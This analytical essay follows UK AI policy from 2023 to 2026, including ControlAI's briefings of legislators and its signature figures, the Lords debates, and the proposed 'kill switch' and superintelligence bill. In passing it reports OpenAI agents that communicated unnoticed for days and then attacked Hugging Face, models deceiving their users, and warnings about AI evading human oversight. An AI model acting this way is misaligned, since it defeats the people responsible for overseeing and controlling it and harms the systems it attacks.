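Each of the three accounts credits the people its sources knew best or were most critical of. None presents the pause letter or Hogarth's essay as the main cause, although Politico suggests both contributed to the press coverage that Sunak responded to.

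### Would it have happened anyway?

ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for the UK's change of course. Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who considers himself an effective altruist, told Politico that groups like his had lobbied the government for years. He doubted they had become better at it and thought the world had become more dangerous.

An episode in Dunn supports him. In 2021 James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had become a Downing Street adviser, tried to warn a group of MPs that AI models could reflect somebody else's politics. One of them asked him, "What's AI?", a question no MP would have needed to ask two years later.

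ChatGPT's release explains why newspapers gave Hogarth space and why MPs would listen, but not why a government that cared about growth chose loss of control as a subject for a summit. When the white paper came out four months after the release, ministers still thought regulation premature. France, Germany and Italy reacted differently to the same chatbot, and spent November 2023 trying to exempt the models behind it from binding rules.

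The company heads had the best access, and on Dunn's account they were raising risks privately by early 2023. But their influence overlapped with that of the alignment community. The extinction statement carried weight largely because the company heads signed it, but a non-profit from that community wrote it and collected the signatures. TIME's sources also remember the company heads talking about opportunities at the 24 May meeting until Sunak changed the subject. If they are right, he was already worried before the meeting.

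He could have picked that up from de Zoete, who was in Downing Street before any of the public letters. That weakens the case that the letters influenced policy, but outsiders may still have done so by shaping de Zoete's views. Hinton had also privately told Alex Burghart, then a minister at the Cabinet Office, that superintelligence carried huge risks. According to someone who was present, he focused on its power to persuade people. He pointed out that Donald Trump, whom nobody thought superintelligent, had sent a crowd to the Capitol just by tweeting.

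*Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023) suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might also have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy. That would help explain why he chose a summit, since he could hold one in five months but could not have passed a major law in that time. It would also help explain why Britain tried to lead an international response before settling its own rules. Gill nonetheless thought people should take Sunak at his word, because the summit was unlikely to win votes. The wish for a legacy also doesn't explain why the summit was about safety, since a summit on AI in medicine would have satisfied it too.

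Outsiders probably changed what UK AI policy was about in 2023, though their private warnings look at least as important as their public ones. The UK might well have held some kind of AI summit without their influence, but a prime minister seems less likely to have discussed extinction at the Royal Society if nobody in the alignment community had spent the previous decade developing the argument. The law did not change, however. In June the New Statesman observed that Sunak had become more careful to acknowledge the dangers but was still pursuing light-touch regulation, and ministers confirmed that policy in February 2024.

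### The objection about present harms

Some researchers thought the change of course had made policy worse. Mhairi Aitken, who studies AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, told Politico that talk of existential risk was distracting from harms AI was already causing. Others complained about the summit's narrow guest list.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give a fuller version of the argument. They wrote it in 2025 for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They accept that long-term risks matter, but object to a way of reasoning they associate with longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. A longtermist multiplies the chance of a disaster by everything that would be lost. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a trillion people could live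 in the future if humanity survives:

0.01 × 10¹² = 10¹⁰

By this calculation, the policy saves ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so it outweighs any measure against a biased benefits system. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probability is only somebody's opinion about an event with no precedent, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which people can check by repeated trials. They also deny that dignity and basic rights belong in such a calculation, and argue that it neglects slower routes to catastrophe. For example, human rights abuses can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate against a serious threat.

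Critics think warnings about losing control of AI suit large companies. They argue that a company will keep its profits if AI stays under control and that profits will no longer matter if it doesn't, so the company has no financial reason to change what it sells this year. But rules against bias or emotional manipulation would cost it money immediately.

The criticism of longtermist arithmetic applies better to philosophers than to the people who issued warnings in 2023. Hogarth, for example, was worried about his own child. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of about 80 million people, even without counting future generations. The 1% is a guess, however, so the objection to guessed probabilities still applies.

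Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for Sunak, instead told MPs that the government saw bias, electoral interference and misinformation as "dimensions of safety", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The new institute's original remit included some of these subjects. The timing also weakens the critics' case. In March 2023, before most of the warnings appeared, ministers had already declined to write new AI laws, so the warnings probably did not prevent a law on present harms. They may have drawn attention away from those harms, though that is harder to measure.

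The evidence on the companies is mixed. Staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft helped write the paper that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took to Downing Street. The paper explored licensing the most powerful models, and critics expected licensing to entrench the firms that already had such models. Miotti himself complained to Politico that parts of the safety movement had become subservient to AI companies. But Dunn reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, protested that the emphasis on safety was putting people off AI. The government never introduced licensing. It adopted voluntary testing, which placed little burden on the companies and let them refuse what they did not like.

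### How long the effect lasted

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to Labour, which had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This promise went further than anything Sunak had offered. In December 2025, an article on LabourList attributed the lack of an AI bill to "competing priorities". There was still no bill in September 2026, and Mondaq did not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, until late 2027 at the earliest.

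In February 2025 the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Ministers then renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, still its chair, said that the focus "from the start has been on security". Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had studied bias and the manipulation of public opinion, and had invited grant applications on those topics.

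In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa describes these changes as a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities. She notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material. Her evidence for a turn away from safety is strong on social harms but much weaker on loss of control. The Paris text was about inclusive and sustainable AI, so a government worried about superintelligence could also have refused to sign it. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched an international fund for alignment research, the central concern of AI safety researchers.

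Bias was therefore the subject cut in 2025, as ministers moved closer to Washington, not while extinction warnings were in the headlines. Critics can fairly answer that bias was easy to cut because ministers had put it in an institute built for a different purpose.

The institute is the most durable result of 2023. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham read MPs a letter in which the institute warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility of extinction, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. If outsiders helped to create the institute, they deserve some credit for its later advice, but their share must be small because three years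 of testing and a summer of security incidents came in between.

### September 2026

The next round of public warnings came from inside Anthropic. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the company and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him. Hubinger wrote that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His figure was a personal judgement, like the probabilities that Müller and Spielkamp criticise, though he was better placed than most to make one.

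In the Commons the same day, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about a story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all humans’* reported that Burnham agreed AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep people safer. Because Davey had asked about a different story, the exchange is weak evidence that Hubinger had influenced Burnham.

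Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the researchers by writing to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Jones acknowledged that some people dismissed the warnings as hype ahead of the companies' share sales, but argued that governments had to step in "either way".

A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to the warnings by praising the AI Security Institute as the best-funded body of its kind, but the government did not offer new powers. Two days after Hubinger's post, the department rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposed emergency shutdown power. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Officials said they were still considering narrower measures.

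On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree safety standards, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months AI could be able to direct a swarm that took over the internet.

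Angela Rayner, a cabinet minister, was "pleased" that companies were discussing threats as well as opportunities, and she too cited the institute. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat doubted that Parliament could keep up. "We can't pass laws against mathematics," he said in LBC's *Angela Rayner ‘pleased’ AI companies talking about threats*.

NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026) reports that Sunak admitted having worried in 2023 that "loss of control" sounded like science fiction, and that he now thought voluntary testing "isn't enough". He was an adviser to Anthropic, so he was endorsing his employer's position.

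Company heads had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so warnings from inside the industry were not new by 2026. That year, the Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* discussed a letter to Burnham from more than 70 MPs and peers, and observed that politicians could no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry. A bigger difference between Sunak's position and Burnham's was that Sunak had no testing institute when the first warnings arrived, and creating one gave him something to announce. Burnham's ministers already had the institute and pointed to it when people asked them for more.

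Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that at the end of September Narayan told other countries to "harden and build defenses". In early October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

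## Briefing legislators: the campaigners' own figures

Campaigners who can't persuade ministers can try the legislators who question them. ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's non-profit, briefs MPs, peers and members of the devolved parliaments one at a time and asks each to take a public position. This is its most visible activity in the UK. Nearly all the figures on this work come from ControlAI or people close to it, although outsiders can check some of them.

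### From a cold email to a signature

The process has five steps, according to an analysis of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author, which is also the source of the count of ministerial meetings. Staff write to legislators they have never met, brief those who accept, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and to use parliamentary tools such as debates and amendments.

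ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. It praises specialised AI but describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security. Then it asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A legislator can sign by sending a short email.

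Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, first looked for legislators with a known interest in AI. This was slow, and writing to those with no known interest worked better than she expected. She kept writing to legislators who did not reply, and some thanked her for it. Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff, and she tried to end each by asking which colleagues might also be interested.

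In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that she changed the format of her briefings after a legislator interrupted her to ask what they could do. The legislator could go home "very aware", she writes, and still not know the next step. She now mentions possible actions earlier in the meeting.

The sources give different start dates for the campaign. García Martínez writes that the briefings began in September 2024 and became systematic in November. ControlAI also gives November on its page about its UK work, while lgonza and the co-author count from December.

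### What legislators knew and what persuaded them

By May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 legislators. She estimated that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Legislators often did not know how developers make these systems, and were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to do so. One assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project because that was its job.

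Lack of time explains much of this. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Few offices can spare anyone to read research on AI, so a campaigner who explains it in person has an advantage over one who publishes a paper.

According to García Martínez, the most useful evidence was the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. When she told legislators herself that AI could cause human extinction, she had to prove it and lacked the authority to do so. She could instead give them the list of signatories, which showed that Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading companies had said it. This gave the statement a second use in 2025, two years after its effect on the news had faded.

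Some legislators replied that company heads were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment. She answered by pointing to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who had risked millions of dollars in shares to criticise their companies. She also brought press articles, which legislators often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Comparisons with bridges and medicines also helped, because engineers and drug companies must meet safety standards before the public uses what they make.

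These are the impressions of the person giving the briefings. She kept about 80% of her presentation constant and experimented with the rest, but she did not compare signing rates for the different versions in either of her reports. Legislators are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she judged success by whether they signed, offered introductions or volunteered to host an event.

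The parliamentary staff and MPs who first saw ControlAI's statement thought the wording was too strong and predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez at times believed them. Early signatories also took a greater risk, since they couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. From the campaign's later success, García Martínez concluded that advocates should be slow to abandon a core message just because a few people dislike it.

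The wording may make signing easier than the staff thought, because signatories only acknowledge that other people have warned about extinction. That is true whether or not a signatory agrees with the warnings, so a cautious MP could defend signing without claiming to know anything about the risk.

### Who was briefed and who signed

García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met the legislator in 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs account for 42% of the 140, peers for 35% and devolved legislators for 22%.

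By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI publishes their names, so the number of signatories is the easiest of its claims to verify. One copy of the list has 121 entries, including the MP Kim Johnson twice. The 120 people on it are 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved legislators, close to the stated total. About three of ControlAI's staff worked on UK legislators, out of a total that grew from nine to 15.

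The list also gives a rough idea of who is easiest to recruit. Applying the percentages to the 140 briefings gives about 59 for MPs, 49 for peers and 31 for devolved legislators. The list names about three MPs for every four the campaign briefed, nine peers for every ten, and as many devolved legislators as it briefed. Some people signed without a briefing, so these ratios are not success rates, but they suggest that MPs, who have the most power over UK law, are the hardest to recruit. Devolved legislators have very little power over AI law and so risk less by signing.

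Small parties are heavily represented. The list includes all four Green and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024, but only 25 of the more than 400 elected for Labour and only three Conservatives.

Lord Alton and Alex Sobel, who each chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights during its AI inquiry, are signatories. That makes it more likely that ControlAI's briefings contributed to the committee's call for a ban on superintelligence. But either man may have agreed to a briefing because he was already worried.

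### How fast the list grew

García Martínez says that progress was slow at first, that the number of supporters then grew steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50, and that growth accelerated after that, as supporters began introducing their colleagues. The published totals support the claim that growth accelerated in 2025, but not that it kept accelerating afterwards.

| Date | Supporters | New supporters per month since the previous date |
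|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 23 | About 4 since December 2024 |
| Early December 2025 | More than 100 | About 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 |
| August 2026 | "125+" | Too few to change the rounded total |

The first total is an estimate based on her statement that one in three of the 70 legislators briefed by then had signed. The December total comes from Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, and the August one from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*.

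The campaign may have run short of receptive legislators by 2026. Its staff may also have spent less time collecting signatures once they had amendments and a bill to work on. The flat total over the summer is more surprising, because the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face became public in July. An incident like that should have made the statement easier to sign and so raised the total, unless ControlAI had stopped asking for signatures or had not updated its website.

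### The 48.5% conversion rate

ControlAI says 48.5% of the legislators it meets who did not already support its campaign go on to sign. This figure excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting started.

Those exclusions are sensible, but they leave many signatures unexplained. Lgonza and the co-author write that the 125 signatories "came from" more than 160 meetings. Applying the rate to 160 gives:

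0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

The rate excludes about 47 signatories. ControlAI attributes five to ten of these signatures to its supporters' emails, so around 40 legislators must have signed for other reasons. Many may have copied colleagues, as García Martínez suggests. ControlAI could then claim some indirect credit, though a legislator who signs because friends have signed may know little about the issue.

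The share of briefed legislators who signed also rose, from one in three in May 2025 to about one in two by early 2026 (ControlAI, 2026). If one in three of the first 70 legislators signed, and half of the first 140, then about two in three of the second 70 signed. The briefings may have improved, or the growing list of supporters may have reassured newcomers. Some of the first 70 may also have signed months later, which would raise the overall rate even if the briefings had not improved.

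Selection bias is a bigger problem. ControlAI says it began by writing to all UK lawmakers. The Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures have about 1,700 members between them, so García Martínez's 140 briefings reached roughly one in twelve. Legislators who give ControlAI 45 minutes are probably more worried about AI than those who ignore its emails, so the rate can't be used to predict what would happen if ControlAI briefed the rest.

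The campaigners' figures do not show how many legislators the meetings persuaded. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, both signatories, had worked on technology policy for years before the campaign began. ControlAI could test the briefings' effect by putting interested legislators on a waiting list and choosing at random whom to brief first. If those still waiting signed or spoke about superintelligence almost as often as those already briefed, the briefings would deserve less credit.

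### Emails from constituents

ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. The UK subscribers have sent politicians over 10,000 emails and are credited with five to ten signatures, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. Briefings look far more productive, with about one signature for every two meetings.

The comparison undervalues the emails, which take little staff time once the website is running and may work by getting MPs to accept meetings. If an MP then signs, the signature is counted as a result of the meeting. García Martínez writes that emails made the problem more prominent in Parliament, and ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of messages from the public. The estimate of five to ten is hard to reconcile with these claims unless most of the emails' effect was indirect.

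ControlAI's larger figure of 160,000 messages covers both the United States and the UK. Most of those messages probably went to American politicians, so the figure does not measure pressure on the UK Parliament.

### The comparison with other campaigns

Lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others that sought endorsements in the UK and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They acknowledge that their ties to ControlAI are a conflict of interest, and ControlAI supplied some of the data.

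The table shows four of their eight comparators. Each rate per staff member is the campaign's annual total divided by the authors' estimate of its parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Request to legislators | Supporters | New supporters per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on superintelligence | 125 in 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
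| Zero Hour | Back the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| The People's Pledge | Support a referendum on EU membership | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Results UK | Join parliamentary groups on international development | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI's results are impressive for a team of three working on an unfamiliar subject. But the claim that it was more efficient than Zero Hour depends on how many people Zero Hour had on the work. If Zero Hour had one, it recruited 45 legislators per staff member each year, more than ControlAI did. If it had one and a half, the two groups' rates were about equal.

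ControlAI's recruitment rate depends on the starting date and on who is counted. If the campaign began in September 2024, the rate falls from 94 signatories a year to 75, below that of the People's Pledge. The People's Pledge total also includes only MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or 35 a year, compared with 87 a year for the People's Pledge. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year.

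The estimate for the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in 2005, probably understates its speed because it spreads the signatures over the three and a half years until the Climate Change Act became law. MPs were signing an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that lapses at the end of each session. The session ended shortly before the government announced its climate bill, 18 months after the launch. If all 412 MPs signed in those 18 months, the rate was about 275 a year, nearly three times ControlAI's.

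The estimate that 8.9% of all parliamentarians had signed is another error in ControlAI's favour. It implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses, but 32 of the 125 signatories are from elsewhere. Adding members of the devolved legislatures to the total lowers the share to about 7%. This removes most of ControlAI's lead over the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which signed up 6.8% of local councillors in two months.

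The campaigners' ratio of 8.7 industry voices to one at the technology department (DSIT) makes more sense given the department's total of 350 meetings, which they report elsewhere in the analysis. If 314 of those were with industry, that would leave 36 others, or about 8.7 to one.

### Were the other campaigns fair comparators?

The campaigns chosen for comparison with ControlAI differ in size, method and political setting, but all are well known and relatively successful. Their success makes it harder for ControlAI to look good, which counts in the comparison's favour. But their differences make some of the comparisons meaningless. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, not legislators, and the speed at which Results UK recruited over 40 years is not a useful measure of its success.

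The comparison's most obvious omission is the ordinary joint letter. In July 2025, organisers took only days to gather signatures from more than 220 MPs for a letter calling on the government to recognise a Palestinian state. Those MPs had known about the issue for years, so the letter needed far less explanation than ControlAI's statement. But it does show that gathering many signatures quickly is less unusual at Westminster than the comparison suggests.

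The authors reply to such examples that ControlAI lacked advantages. It started with no founders from inside Parliament, no contacts there, no celebrity support and, they say, no existing public sentiment on its issue. They count public sentiment as an advantage for the People's Pledge because a poll found that 61% of people wanted a referendum. By that standard, ControlAI had the same advantage, since 87% of people in its own poll wanted developers to prove their systems safe. It could also draw on the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and Labour's election promise of binding regulation.

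The campaigns also differed in how much they asked of MPs. The authors rate ControlAI's request as demanding because it is public, specific and somewhat controversial. They give Zero Hour's the same rating, although backing a named bill ties an MP to its detailed provisions. They rate the People's Pledge as only moderately demanding, yet 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum in October 2011, while no signatory of ControlAI's statement had to vote against their party to keep their word.

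Signatures do not predict legislation well either. The Big Ask ended in a climate law, but Zero Hour's bill has still not passed, even though the campaign has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI. Lgonza and their co-author accept that signatures are not policy and that many campaigns stall at this point. They also admit they can't know how many legislators would have reached the same view on their own.

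They answer that ControlAI must have been the main cause, since UK legislators were the only ones who had signed up to such a strong warning. This argument is weak by itself, because the UK government had also hosted a summit on the subject at Bletchley. Canada provides better evidence. One member of ControlAI's staff met 100 Canadian legislators in about nine months, and by August 2026 more than 30 supported the campaign. If the British results had come only from the summit or Labour's promise, the same approach should have done worse in Canada.

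### What a signature commits anyone to

A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it promised at the election. The statement does not mention a bill or say what the regulation should require. It also does not define "the most powerful AI systems", so a signatory could be satisfied with compulsory testing, a licensing scheme or a total ban.

ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article from September 2026, that merely slowing development would do nothing about the danger. García Martínez explains that the statement was meant to build a coalition, and that staff could discuss prohibition with legislators once they understood the problem. This is a normal way to campaign, but ControlAI's website displays its 125 supporters directly below a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a visitor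 could easily assume that they had all endorsed a ban.

Press reports differ about what the legislators support. In December 2025, Digital Watch described them as urging binding rules. The following July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described a campaign for governments to recognize AI as such a threat. Both descriptions fit the statement, and neither mentions a ban.

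Baroness Berger, the Labour peer who was leading the effort, told Ahmed that success would mean recognition of the threat, "guardrails", and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Such investment is compatible with banning superintelligence, but it is not one of ControlAI's demands. A signature may also be a poor guide to how someone acts in office. Viscount Camrose was the minister for AI when the government declined to legislate in February 2024, and he signed after leaving the post.

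The September 2026 letter to Andy Burnham that Stan reported is a better test of commitment, because its 70 or more signatories asked him to back a specific bill. They would make up about three-quarters of the statement's 93 signatories at Westminster if all of them had signed it, and a smaller share if some had not. Within two years of its first briefings, the campaign had still persuaded a substantial group of legislators to make a much more demanding request.

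Those legislators could also change their minds. García Martínez found that most knew little about AI, and several told her that technology companies often lobbied them about its benefits. If one meeting can persuade a legislator to sign, a company with more staff may be able to undo that with several meetings. Some of the 32 signatories in the devolved legislatures may also have lost their seats, because Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the May count.

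### Briefings in the European Parliament

Campaigners have taken the same warning to Brussels, but they have not published comparable figures. In late February 2026, Stuart Russell, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, and Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI, addressed members of the European Parliament. PauseAI is a non-profit that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

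Russell told the MEPs that the world was heading towards a loss of control, while Uuk concentrated on jobs. Fournes asked them to support a pause in developing superintelligence. He argued that the EU could act without American approval because the machines needed to make advanced AI chips come from the Dutch company ASML and use German optics. About 100 people demonstrated outside Parliament afterwards.

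Several MEPs responded warmly, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, called loss of control a real threat. Saskia Bricmont thought political momentum was building towards a moratorium. The remarks are evidence of access and some agreement. PauseAI does not say how many MEPs attended, and nobody appears to have asked them to sign anything, so there is no conversion rate to compare with ControlAI's.

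ControlAI's own August figures cover more than 400 legislators in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany, but include no number for the European Parliament. ControlAI's work in Germany could still affect EU law through the Council, where Germany's government has a vote.

The Brussels campaigners may have less use for a list of names. An MEP can table an amendment without overcoming a government majority, so the Future of Life Institute offered legislators draft articles for the AI Act. MEPs, unlike British backbenchers, must also publish their meetings with lobbyists. A researcher could therefore find out whom the Institute met in Brussels without relying on the Institute's own count, but would have to trust ControlAI's figure for the number of legislators it briefed at Westminster.

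## What Parliament and the government did with the campaign's proposals

After ControlAI briefed legislators, its supporters got superintelligence discussed in both houses of Parliament. Ministers turned down each of the group's main requests, although in October 2026 they proposed powers of their own over AI developers. The speeches and ministers' replies are in Hansard, Parliament's official transcript, and each bill has a public page listing its amendments.

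### The Lords debates of January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, secured the first debate, on 8 January. According to Parallel Parliament, which republishes Hansard, he called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". His formal question quoted a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing on the subject for peers.

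Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, secured the second debate, on 29 January. He asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me". Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group and said this was the second such debate within a month.

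Andrea Miotti's claim that ControlAI's work led to two Lords debates therefore has some official support. The thanks from speakers show that the group helped at least two of them, but Hunt might have raised the subject anyway, and MI5's warning had given Fairfax an official reason to do so.

Some of the ideas were older than the campaign. Hunt cited the committee on human fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. The Church Times quotes a speaker who admired it for considering the moral question "before, not after, the technology was available". The comparison is loose, because the first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, four years before the committee started work. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that a Lords committee on AI had recommended Warnock's approach eight years earlier, without success.

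Ministers were polite but conceded little. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told peers on 26 January that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, and that the AI Security Institute was tracking abilities "that would test the limits of human control".

Three days later Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister, agreed with the campaigners that AI had to remain "secure and controllable", but argued that Britain would be safest as a world leader in developing and deploying it. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) describes this as a way of dismissing Hunt's request.

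On 3 February the government told peers it would legislate on AI "where necessary", but carefully and without "stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament.

### Sobel's amendment in the Commons

By May 2026 Alex Sobel had made a more limited request, proposing New Clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that tightens security rules for essential services and some of their suppliers. Ministers had already found parliamentary time for the bill, so this avoided the main weakness of a private member's bill, which is the lack of such time.

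NC12 would have let a secretary of state shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Under the procedure described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would install the equipment needed to obey an order and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would give as much notice as they could, so that an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, the operator would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting.

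Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including Labour's John McDonnell and Dawn Butler and the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Desmond Swayne. ControlAI also backed it, but the government did not.

MPs considered new clauses to the bill on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Clement-Jones was still complaining in September that ministers lacked a shutdown power, so it did not get into the bill.

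The bill contained a related power from the start in clause 43, which allows ministers to direct regulated organisations on national security grounds. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked in committee on 10 February whether Parliament could scrutinise these directions even when ministers had redacted them, and the minister said yes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Ministers might have been able to use such a direction against a data centre hosting a dangerous system. NC12 would have made the power explicit and required data centres to prepare for its use.

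### The Lords amendment and the "kill switch"

Clement-Jones proposed a similar emergency power in early September. TechRadar reported that he called it a "vital safety net" for use as a last resort. It would also have covered data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that companies were responsible for developing their products safely, LBC reported. The government also argued that people could still build or misuse a blocked model elsewhere. That argument is good for a model running on American servers but weaker for one running in a British data centre, the case Miotti had used to defend NC12.

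TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and services, so switching them all off to stop one fault could do more damage than the fault. The article also argues that a shutdown power would not have prevented the year's incidents, which it attributes to poor configuration and monitoring.

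A minister could use the power to stop an attack in progress only if somebody had noticed the attack, even if, as supporters could argue, the power was not meant to prevent attacks. In July, AI agents at OpenAI communicated for several days without anyone noticing, and then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A British minister would also have had trouble giving orders about agents run by an American company.

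### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September, Sobel introduced the much more ambitious bill that ControlAI had written. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The Commons can let an MP introduce a bill this way without committing to support it.

In his speech, Sobel compared a superintelligence built in Britain to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as Pinsent Masons reported. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating such a system, and offenders could face large fines or imprisonment.

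The bill defines superintelligence by its possible effects, whereas most definitions compare a system's abilities with a person's. According to Mondaq, it covers an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A court would therefore have to decide whether the system could do that much damage, and whether it could do so by defeating those authorities.

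A program that plays perfect chess meets neither condition. A system that could lock engineers out of the electricity grid might meet both, even if it was poor at everything else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might not qualify, because they got round a private company's controls and it is unclear whether a company would count as a relevant authority.

The campaign had been using a similar idea since the spring. When Miotti defended NC12, he described superintelligent AI as "AI that can autonomously compromise national security". The definition was therefore probably not a response to the July attack, though the attack made it easier to explain.

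An effects-based definition is hard to enforce, because nobody can be certain what a system can do until it exists. A ban that applied only to finished systems might come too late. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that developers could use to create a superintelligence. The authorities would monitor these and restrict them before they could make a material contribution.

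Computing power is the obvious example, but the chips that could train a dangerous system are also used to train weather models and medical tools. A regulator that set the limit too low would obstruct ordinary research, while too high a limit would make the ban hard to enforce.

The bill would also require the government to seek an international agreement aimed at a global ban. This partly answers the objection that a British ban would only move development abroad, but ministers could comply with the requirement without securing an agreement.

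### The letter to Andy Burnham

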